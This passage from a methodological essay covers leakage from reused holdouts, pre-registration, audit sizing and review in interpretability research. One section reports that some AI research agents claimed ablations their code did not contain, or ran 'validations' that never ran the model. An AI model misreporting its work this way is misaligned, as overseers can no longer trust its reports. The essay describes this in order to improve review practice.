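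Otterson responded by running a second experiment rather than softening the claim. Claude wrote one set of starter tests, and Otterson froze it and continued from it in three ways: with no critic, with the Claude critic and with the OpenAI critic. Otterson repeated this five times on each of four modules. Otterson published the protocol before writing the software to run it, and committed each frozen set to the project's version history before any critic used it.

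When both critics started from identical tests, the Claude critic caught an average of 78% of the remaining defects (95% interval 59% to 94%), and the OpenAI critic caught about 18 percentage points more (4 to 35). However, 39 of the OpenAI critic's 66 extra catches came from a single run. In that run, the software had rejected one of Claude's replies for its format, and another of Claude's replies had hit the new limit of 32,000 tokens. The software recorded the cut-off this time, so Otterson could report the gap both with that run and without it. Without it, the gap was 13 points.

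This is one case without a control, so it doesn't show that reviewers from another family are better. Another reading by a reviewer from the same family might have found the fault too. A proper test would plant known faults in several studies and give both kinds of reviewer the same number of attempts to find them.

Using reviewers from different model families may still help, because they are probably less likely to miss the same faults than two models from one family. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 9% of faults will escape both. If they always miss the same faults, 30% will escape, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Otterson cites research suggesting that language models increasingly make the same errors, so even reviewers from different families may miss some of the same faults.

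### An alarm for reused outputs

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested whether small code models do better when the prompt includes their own failed program. The study used 290 task-model pairs for which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each pair got four new attempts under each of five kinds of prompt. The models solved 26 of the 290 when the prompt contained only the task, and 8 when it also contained the failed program. İşcan had noticed this difference in an unplanned comparison in an earlier run, and pre-registered it for the new one.

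An adversarial review of the earlier run had caught a bug in how the analysis combined results. Different models had attempted many of the same tasks, but the analysis identified each result only by its task, so it merged results from different models and reduced 290 rows to 202. İşcan fixed this before issuing that run's verdict and added an automatic check that the overall counts equal the sum of the counts for each benchmark and model. A feature study could lose data the same way if it tested each prompt at several layers but stored the results by prompt alone. A reviewer can catch this by counting the results, since 40 prompts at three layers should give 120.

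İşcan also checked whether any output from the earlier run had ended up in the new data. A program compared fingerprints of the prompts and outputs from both runs. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and identical texts always have the same one. A rule fixed beforehand required the verdict "AUDIT-FAILURE" if there was any match. The program found matches in 34 of about 7,000 records, so the run failed.

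İşcan concluded that this was a false alarm. The two runs deliberately shared some prompts, and the matching records had different random seeds, so the models had apparently written the same program twice. İşcan amended the rule so that matching texts are counted but no longer fail the run, while a repeated seed or an inconsistent record of origin still does. Before computing the new verdict, İşcan tested the amended rule on planted faults, including a copied seed that it had to reject. The run then passed, and the paper reports both verdicts.

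A reader may still want to see the original verdict. Mayner amended a protocol before there were any test results, but İşcan changed this rule afterwards and had an interest in the outcome. The evidence for a false alarm comes from records made by İşcan's own software, and the data are available only on request. İşcan accepts that the amended verdict carries less weight than an unamended pre-registration would.

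The alarm probably made little difference to the main comparison. None of the matches came from prompts with only the task, and 17 came from prompts that added only the failed program. Fewer than 2% of the outputs from those prompts passed even the first set of tests, so replacing 17 of them with new outputs would probably not add any successes. A reviewer could settle this by asking for the results without the 34 records.

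### Reuse that the alarm could not detect

The program looked for copied outputs, but İşcan had openly reused something more important, the 290 pairs in which the effects had first appeared. New attempts at the same tasks rule out a lucky set of outputs, but the effects could still be due to chance in which tasks were sampled.

On the 290 pairs, the prompts with only the task had a net advantage of 18 in both runs. On 60 other pairs, the advantage was 1. The original rate would predict about 4, so the difference could easily be chance. Another comparison tested whether adding real test results to the failed program helped more than adding generic advice. Real results had a net advantage of 15 on the original pairs and a net disadvantage of 2 on the new ones. İşcan reports all these results and claims only to have confirmed the effects with fresh outputs, not on fresh tasks. Otterson's second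 experiment has a similar limit, because it used new starter tests on four of the original five modules.

The same limit applies to a steering experiment in which a researcher samples new answers to the same 40 prompts.

### What to ask for in a feature study

A reviewer who suspects that a reused holdout has inflated an effect can ask for the following.

| Request | Possible sign of reuse |
|---|---|
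| A log of every run on the holdout, including failed and abandoned runs | Several versions of the feature have scores on the same prompts |
| The dates of changes to the feature and the pass rule, beside the dates of results | A change follows soon after a disappointing result |
| The full list of prompts in each split | Sentences in different splits differ by only a word or two |
| Every change to the metric, the label or the exclusions, with a date and a reason | The changes came after the results and nearly all raised the score |
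| A new run of the final version on prompts that nobody has used | The effect shrinks |

Abandoned runs matter because they can outnumber the ones in the paper. In Otterson's first experiment, the counted runs cost $4.23 and all recorded runs cost $11.05. Otterson recorded each run and listed every departure from the protocol in an append-only file. The software also blocked any run whose protocol did not exactly match the committed version.

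Fingerprints are a poor way to find near-duplicate prompts, because changing a single word produces a completely different fingerprint. İşcan's program flagged 34 apparently harmless matches but would have missed a reworded copy. To find near-duplicates, a reviewer can replace the nouns and names in each prompt with placeholders, compare the resulting templates, and read the closest pairs.

Auditors who repeat an experiment on new prompts still need to check its metric. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors repeat the experiment on held-out descriptions of patients and find effects of a similar size. But the study had measured only the probability of the label "urgent". If restoring one component raises this probability from 0.30 to 0.40 and raises the probability of "not urgent" by the same amount, the component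 seems important even though it doesn't help the model choose between the two labels. When the auditors compare the scores of both labels, they find that several components have little effect or the opposite effect, and the study's main claim fails.

The reviewer should also test the automatic checks. İşcan tested the software on eight planted faults before generating any data. In a feature study, the reviewer could copy one refinement prompt into the holdout, change a noun, and see whether the near-duplicate check finds it.

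### Reading an invented log

Suppose the researcher with the question feature reports that it sorts 95% of held-out prompts correctly, above the 90% she required. The reviewer asks for her run log and commit history (the record of saved changes to her files) and puts the entries from both in chronological order.

| Time | Run or commit | Fingerprint of prompt file | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
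| Monday 10:05 | Run 1 | 7c1e | 27 of 40 |
| Monday 10:40 | Commit: raise the threshold | | |
| Monday 10:45 | Run 2 | 7c1e | 30 of 40 |
| Monday 14:20 | Commit: switch to a unit in layer 14 | | |
| Monday 14:30 | Run 3 | 7c1e | 33 of 40 |
| Tuesday 9:30 | Commit: narrow the label | | |
| Tuesday 9:35 | Run 5 | 7c1e | 36 of 40 |
| Tuesday 9:50 | Commit: remove two prompts | | |
| Tuesday 9:55 | Run 6 | b204 | 36 of 38 |
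| Tuesday 10:10 | Commit: require at least 90% correct | | |

The fingerprint 7c1e appears in four runs, and the feature or its label changed before each new score. Only run 1, which scored 68%, was a fair test.

The fingerprint changes before run 6, but the number of correct prompts stays at 36. When the reviewer compares the two files, she finds that the two prompts missing from the run 6 file had both failed in run 5. Removing them raised the score from 90% to 95% without any improvement in the feature. The researcher also set the 90% requirement 15 minutes after the last result.

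When the reviewer asks why run 4 is missing, the researcher remembers that she tried a unit in layer 13 and deleted the output because it was worse. The deleted run still counts as an attempt.

A clean history would show the final version and the pass rule, followed by one run on a prompt file that appears nowhere else. The dates need some independent support because anyone can set a commit's date by hand. Otterson published 20 of the 21 frozen sets of starter tests before any critic used them, so a public record supports the order for those 20.

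### A permanent place for reviews

Peer reviewers usually judge a paper once, before publication, and later checks of interpretability results are often hard to find. Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment by a researcher who retested a well-known explanation of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Using a different test, the researcher recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Lan and colleagues also describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A third paper found that both accounts were partly right, but that the two papers' methods made their results impossible to compare.

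Lan and colleagues propose a shared website where such checks would continue after publication. Researchers could post failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments, and comment on a single plot or claim. Each claim would link to the claims and evidence it depends on. If a reviewer showed that a feature's holdout had been used to refine it, anyone following a later claim based on that feature could receive a warning. Recurring problems would lead to guidelines, which users could dispute and revise. Reviewers could build a public record of their work, as programmers do on GitHub, or remain anonymous.

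Lan and colleagues answer five objections. The first is that a method needs no audit if it works in practice. They reply that someone still has to define "works", and that the usual benchmark for steering may not resemble real use. The second is that standards would restrict research. They reply that the guidelines should be minimal and that users could remove arbitrary ones. The third is that good practice is too hard to define. They reply that a guideline needn't set an exact threshold, and that a study unable to follow one could count as less certain. The fourth is that it's too early for standards, but they argue that the field will be harder to organise later. The fifth is that techniques change too quickly, and they reply that general approaches such as steering and activation patching are likely to last.

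The last three objections are weak arguments against keeping basic records of holdout use. A researcher can log her runs and record when she set her pass rule whatever technique she uses, and nobody needs to agree on what makes a good feature. The time reviewers must spend is a more serious problem, because checking someone else's log currently earns little credit. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no users yet, so we don't know whether public credit would attract enough reviewers.

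An open website would also be a bad place to keep unused test prompts. Once they are public, researchers can refine features on them and future models may train on them. The website could publish the log and the prompts after a test, but someone would have to keep the prompts private until then.

### Reviewing the work of agents

Tan (2025) argued in a November talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the bottleneck was now reviewing and trusting the work of AI agents, rather than getting them to run interpretability experiments. A person can read the invented log in a few minutes, but not the history of an agent that tried 2,500 designs.

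Tan and two colleagues were therefore building a reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent. It takes a research agent's plan, code and findings, and checks whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the findings, and whether they hold in new situations. The team found that some research agents reported ablations their code didn't contain. In another case, the supposed validation only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given. It never ran the model, so it could not have shown that the component mattered.

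Tan said that nobody yet knew how to evaluate the reviewing agent. Even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. An ordinary program can reliably do the parts of a leakage review that need much less judgement, such as counting the runs on each prompt file or finding a pass rule that was set after the result. Deciding whether two prompts are too similar, or whether a new label was a response to particular failures, is harder to automate.

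### When the review itself goes wrong

False alarms become common when a study has many automatic checks. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly fails 2% of sound studies, about a third of sound studies will fail at least one. Researchers will then get used to explaining failures away, and may explain away a real one. They can reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which failures end the study and which only call for an investigation. It is also better for someone with no stake in the result to decide whether an alarm was false.

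A review can't find a run that was never logged, such as one in a separate notebook, because gaps in the log's numbering reveal only deleted entries. If the history seems incomplete, the reviewer has to test the result on prompts the researcher has never had access to.

An adversarial review can turn into another round of refinement. If the reviewer reports that a feature fails on negated questions and the researcher adjusts the threshold in response, the researcher has used the reviewer's prompts to tune the feature, and testing the new version requires a new set of prompts.

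## How large an audit must be and what must be fixed beforehand

A researcher who has finished refining a feature needs fresh prompts to test it, and has to decide how many to use before she sees any results. If she bases that number on the effect she measured on a reused holdout, the audit will be too small to detect the real effect, because reusing the holdout inflates the measured one.

### Sizing an audit from an inflated estimate

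Take the best of 20 equally good variants, whose ablation effect reads 0.25 on the holdout although its true effect is 0.10. The effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The researcher plans a one-sided test at the 5% level, which a feature with no effect would pass 5% of the time. She also wants an 80% chance of passing if the feature works, which is called the test's power. The number of prompts she needs is

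n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation / effect)²

A reading has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero to pass, and the extra 0.842 in the formula gives the audit 80% power. By this formula, an audit needs 25 prompts to detect an effect of 0.25 and 155 to detect an effect of 0.10.

With 25 prompts, the standard error is 0.5/√25, or 0.10. The true effect is only one standard error above zero, so the audit has a 26% chance of passing, and she will probably conclude that a working feature doesn't work. If the audit does pass, the measured effect will be at least 0.16 and will average about 0.22, which will seem to confirm the inflated 0.25.

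| Effect used for planning | Prompts needed | Chance of passing if the true effect is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 26% |
| 0.20 | 39 | 35% |
| 0.15 | 69 | 51% |
| 0.10 | 155 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 619 | Over 99% |

She doesn't know the true effect, so she should plan for the smallest effect she would still want to report. She can estimate the standard deviation from the refinement prompts, but if she dropped the awkward ones, the estimate may be too small. With a standard deviation of 0.6, she would need 223 prompts instead of 155. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) similarly proposes using a pilot to predict how much data a claim about a network's mechanism will need, then registering the claim and that amount of data, as clinical trials do.

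A small audit also can't correct the original estimate. If 25 prompts give an estimate of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30, which includes both zero and 0.25. With 155 prompts, it runs from 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes both. Measuring the effect to within 0.05 would take 385 prompts.

Very large effects need far fewer examples. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied cases in which a language model writes a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a single direction from the activations flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in held-out calculus problems. The 95% interval for the success rate is wide, from about 66% to nearly 100%, but even the lower end is a large effect.

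### What a failed audit could have found

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, looked for signs that language models had seen benchmark questions during training by comparing each model's accuracy on the published wording with its accuracy on two new wordings. They tested five open models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks and found no advantage for the published wording that met their registered rule.

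They then planted advantages of known size in resampled versions of their data to see how large an advantage the audit could have detected. A confidence interval for the difference in accuracy detected a ten-point advantage in 96% of simulated audits on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in all of those on ARC, a set of science questions. But the registered rule also required the advantage to exceed any difference on private control questions, which no model could have seen. The full rule detected the ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC.

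The main problem was the small number of controls, only 60 for mathematics and 40 for science. A feature study can also have too few controls. Suppose the researcher requires a feature's ablation effect to be larger on questions than on statements, and the true effect on statements is zero. With 155 questions but only 40 statements, the power falls from 80% to about 30%. She would need about 310 of each to return to 80%.

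Opoku and Banahene responded by registering a larger audit with 800 mathematics questions and 900 controls. In their simulations, an audit with only 300 controls almost never detected a ten-point advantage in three of the five models. With 900, it detected one at least 95% of the time in every model, though its chance of detecting a five-point advantage still ranged from 0% to 67%. They haven't run this audit, because the registration requires both of them to read a random sample of the questions first.

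### Testing as the results come in

The audit's size must be fixed beforehand because each early check gives a feature with no effect another chance to pass. Suppose the researcher plans 155 prompts but runs the test after every 31 and stops as soon as it passes. A feature with no effect has a 5% chance of passing at each check. Because the checks share data, the overall false-positive rate is lower than five independent tests would give, but it still rises to about 13%, or about 14% for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Adding 50 prompts to an audit that has narrowly failed, then testing again, also raises the false-positive rate.

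Choosing between two analyses has a similar effect. An earlier draft of *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reported whichever of two ways of coding the data gave a significant result. The paper gives the resulting error rate as about 9.75%, the figure for two independent tests. Two codings of the same answers overlap, so the true rate was probably somewhat lower.

A researcher who wants to look at results early can plan for it, for example by testing at the 1% level at each of five looks, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes an "anytime-valid" method for interpretability experiments in which researchers monitor results as they come in or target suspected failures. Such methods let a researcher stop at any time without raising the false-positive rate, but they usually need more prompts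 than a fixed-size test of the same power.

### What to commit

The table shows what else to settle before the audit, besides the number of prompts, using the invented question feature as an example.

| Commitment | Example |
|---|---|
| The frozen feature | The unit in layer 14, with its SAE, threshold and label |
| The prompts or their generator | The prompt file, or the program, source text and random seed that will produce it |
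| Exclusions | Remove exact duplicates before running the model, and nothing afterwards |
| Metric | The fall in the probability of a question mark, averaged over all questions that fit the label |
| Pass rule | The average fall is significantly above zero and larger than for a random unit |
| What follows a failure | Report the result, withdraw the claim, and test any revised feature on new prompts |

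Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, and recorded these choices before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and they report the six that didn't. Many of their descriptive figures combine both sets of cases, so readers should look for the held-out results.

Excluding answers can bias a result when the intervention affects which answers are excluded. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* leaves out answers whose sources nobody could verify, and the experimental conditions may affect how many such answers there are. Its registration therefore required a check for this bias, and the paper also reports an analysis that excludes no answers. Similarly, if steering a feature makes the model incoherent on the hardest prompts, dropping the incoherent answers will make steering look more successful than it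 was.

A pass rule should name a simple baseline as well as a significance level. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied programs that search for better harnesses, meaning the prompts, settings and code around a language model. Two of the harnesses they tested raised a model's accuracy by 34 percentage points, to about 54%, but always giving the most common answer would also have scored 54%. Similarly, if 80% of prompts are questions, a feature that sorts questions from other prompts with 80% accuracy does no better than labeling every prompt a question.

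Researchers also need to write down beforehand what they will do if a result is unwelcome, because that is when they are most tempted to reinterpret the test. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the plan for every paid experiment stated what would follow from a null or adverse result. Two of these plans took effect. One ended work on a predictor and the other cancelled a launch, both outcomes that the paper says its authors would have preferred to avoid.

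### Hashes and timestamps

A researcher can commit to a prompt file without revealing it by publishing its hash, the fingerprint described earlier. After the audit she releases the file, and anyone can compute its hash to confirm that it is the file she committed to, though the hash doesn't show when she wrote it.

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and creation times for 16 planning documents, but the times come from the researchers' own computer. The paper offers them "as a record, not as proof". *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) also relies on local timestamps and reports using no outside registry. Only a private repository records when Xu and Chen froze the plans for their first three studies. They published the plans, so readers can check the files against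 the hashes, but they acknowledge that readers can't verify the dates.

An outside registry solves this by recording the date independently. The Open Science Framework, where Xu and Chen registered their fourth study, also lets researchers keep a plan private for a time. But a registry can't ensure that researchers follow the plan. Xu and Chen's plan required them to record hashes of the exact inputs before the first replication run, and they didn't. They classified this as a deviation only after they knew the results, and now treat all the study's findings as descriptive.

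A hash can also reveal the hidden text if that text is easy to guess. Xu and Chen accidentally uploaded a list of hashes to an AI service, some of them hashes of prompts that contained the correct answer. Anyone who knew the rest of such a prompt could try each possible answer until the hash matched, so Xu and Chen excluded seven test items. For a small set of prompts built from known templates, it is safer to hash the whole file together with a long random string and release the string afterwards.

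A timestamp on a plan doesn't show what the researcher already knew when she wrote it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calls pre-registration "a claim about ordering" and lists the data its researchers had seen before they registered, including the results of two trial runs. A feature study could similarly list every prompt the researcher had read or run before the date of her plan.

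### When an audit set is spent

If the feature fails the audit and the researcher changes it in response, the audit prompts become refinement data, though the result still applies to the original feature.

She can test the revised feature on another fresh set, but she should report how many audits she has run. If five versions all have no effect and each gets a fresh audit at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. Each audit is sound by itself, but reporting only the one that passed introduces the error.

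Earlier results can influence the design of a later test even if the thing being tested stays the same. Opoku and Banahene sensibly used their first audit as a pilot to choose the size and rules of the larger one. But the 800 questions in the larger audit include the original 200, and Opoku and Banahene have already run all five models on those with the settings they plan to use, so they know a quarter of the data in advance. Reporting the 600 new questions separately would show whether they support the same conclusion.

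### New prompts from old templates

The cheapest way to make 160 prompts is to fill in a few sentence templates with different nouns. Suppose the researcher writes 8 new templates and uses each 20 times. Prompts from the same template will tend to show similar effects, so assume that these have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of independent prompts is then

160 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 24

The audit has lost most of its power and is about as weak as the one with 25 prompts. If she calculates the standard error as though all 160 prompts were independent, a feature with no average effect will pass about 26% of the time instead of 5%. Opoku and Banahene treat a question and its rewordings as a single unit for the same reason. With 80 templates used twice each, the 160 prompts would provide as much information as about 123 independent ones.

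Reusing the templates from the refinement prompts is worse, because the researcher has already adjusted the feature to suit them. A thousand more prompts from the same templates would give her a precise measurement of an effect that may not exist in other sentences.

Evidence from model training suggests that rewording a used example doesn't make it new. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on the published wording of 100 mathematics questions. Compared with accuracy on questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on unseen rewordings. About 76% of the gain carried over to the rewordings (interval 50% to 113%). A reworded refinement prompt will probably also share much of what made the original easy or hard, although refining a feature isn't the same as training a model.

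A new prompt can also be almost identical to the old one. In CleanScore, 21 of the 200 mathematics questions had at least one new version that was very close to the original. The closest changed only one of nineteen words, replacing "bag" with "jacket". Opoku and Banahene had limited similarity for the science questions but not for the mathematics questions.

### When prompts are scarce

Some concepts are too rare for a large audit. If the researcher can find only 80 suitable prompts, she could refine the feature on 40 and test it on the other 40. Splitting the sample this way removes selection bias, but the test has only about 35% power if the true effect is 0.10.

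In cross-fitting, she refines the feature on the first half of the data and measures it on the second, then swaps the halves and repeats. The average of the two measurements uses all 80 prompts, which raises the power to roughly 56% if both halves lead to the same feature. If they lead to different features, the average measures how well her method of finding features works and is less informative about either feature alone.

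The second refinement also has to start without knowledge from the first. An automated loop can do this if a new agent begins with no access to the earlier results, but a person who has read the failures in the first half can't forget them. Ordinary sample splitting is usually the more honest choice for a researcher working by hand.

Cross-fitting is the form of sample splitting that Berman and colleagues found best at removing bias between similar options. But correcting for bias often makes an estimate more variable. When the options differed moderately, resampling methods, which estimate the bias by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data, often had lower overall error.

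Shrinkage doesn't require a second set of prompts. It moves a reading towards the average effect in similar studies, and moves noisier readings further. Suppose earlier audits suggest that features of this kind have an average effect of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of a reading from 40 prompts is also about 0.08, so the reading and the earlier average get equal weight, and a reading of 0.25 becomes 0.15. This is closer to the true effect of 0.10, but it depends on earlier audits, which an interpretability researcher may not have.

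Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a version of this method on 167 online experiments that each had a replication. The average error was 21% lower than when they took the original results at face value. Even with shrinkage, they say, a researcher who tests one proposed change several times and uses only the tests that pass still has to correct for that choice. Testing twenty versions of a feature with the same true effect is close to this case.

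Shrinkage can give a better estimate than the raw reading and can help the researcher choose a realistic audit size. Shrinkage doesn't test whether the feature works on new prompts, so she should use fresh ones whenever she can get them.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a standard procedure for claims about how networks work. It has three stages:

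1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register the rule for testing it, and only then generate the test data. The test uses networks that played no part in finding the mechanism.
2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism directly, with suitable controls and several strengths of intervention, and report the effect sizes.
3. **Validate.** Check whether the claim holds under different conditions without adjusting any settings.

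Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The claim was about dimensions of a network's internal state that don't change with the input. On 300 fresh networks, the rule found 92% of the actual cases, and 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct. All 393 interventions on the proposed mechanism had the predicted effect, as did all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds, so the procedure could reject a claim.

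The framework is for claims about a population of networks, and Bugaud could train hundreds of small ones. A claim about one SAE unit in one language model has no such population, so its test set would have to be prompts. The third stage would then test the unit on other kinds of text, with its threshold and label unchanged. Bugaud also gives guidelines for the sample size at each stage.

### The argument over pre-registration

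The main objection to pre-registration is that researchers can't plan exploratory work. In the invented example, the researcher had no reason to try layer 14 until she saw the unit in layer 12 fail. A plan written on the first day would have committed her to the wrong unit, and she would have learned less by following it.

The usual reply is that only the final confirmation needs to be registered. A researcher can try as many layers and labels as she likes, provided she reports that work as exploration and then freezes one version for the audit. Agarwal and colleagues did this, as did the Gemma study, which used reserved passages to settle its plan. I think this answers the objection, because the plan starts only when the researcher is ready to make a claim.

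A second objection is that a registered test can be badly chosen. Opoku and Banahene's plan limited replies to 320 tokens, which cut off 41% of one model's answers to the mathematics questions and their rewordings. With a limit of 768 tokens, another model's score rose from 71% to 93%. Their conclusion about the published wording didn't change, but they could have caught the problem with a short trial run. Registering only the final test doesn't prevent this mistake, and a bad final test uses up fresh prompts.

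Registration can also expose a bad test. In one experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained a model on 100 science questions to see whether their audit would detect the training. The training appeared to succeed, but accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points because they had trained the model to give the letter of the correct option, while the scorer compared the full text of the options. They had registered a requirement that the training raise accuracy, so the experiment failed and they drew no conclusion about the audit.

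The same plan ruled out further studies on those questions, whatever the result. Opoku and Banahene ran another anyway, after correcting the training examples, and accuracy rose by 49 points relative to untrained questions. They report both studies and say readers who object can treat the failed one as the result. This is a reasonable way to handle a rule that turned out to be too strict, because readers can see the rule and the reason for breaking it.

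Their plans also banned extra training runs, to stop anyone from repeating an experiment until it gave a convenient answer. The ban also prevented useful replication, so they overrode it and reported every run. They now recommend stating the number of runs in advance and promising to report them all.
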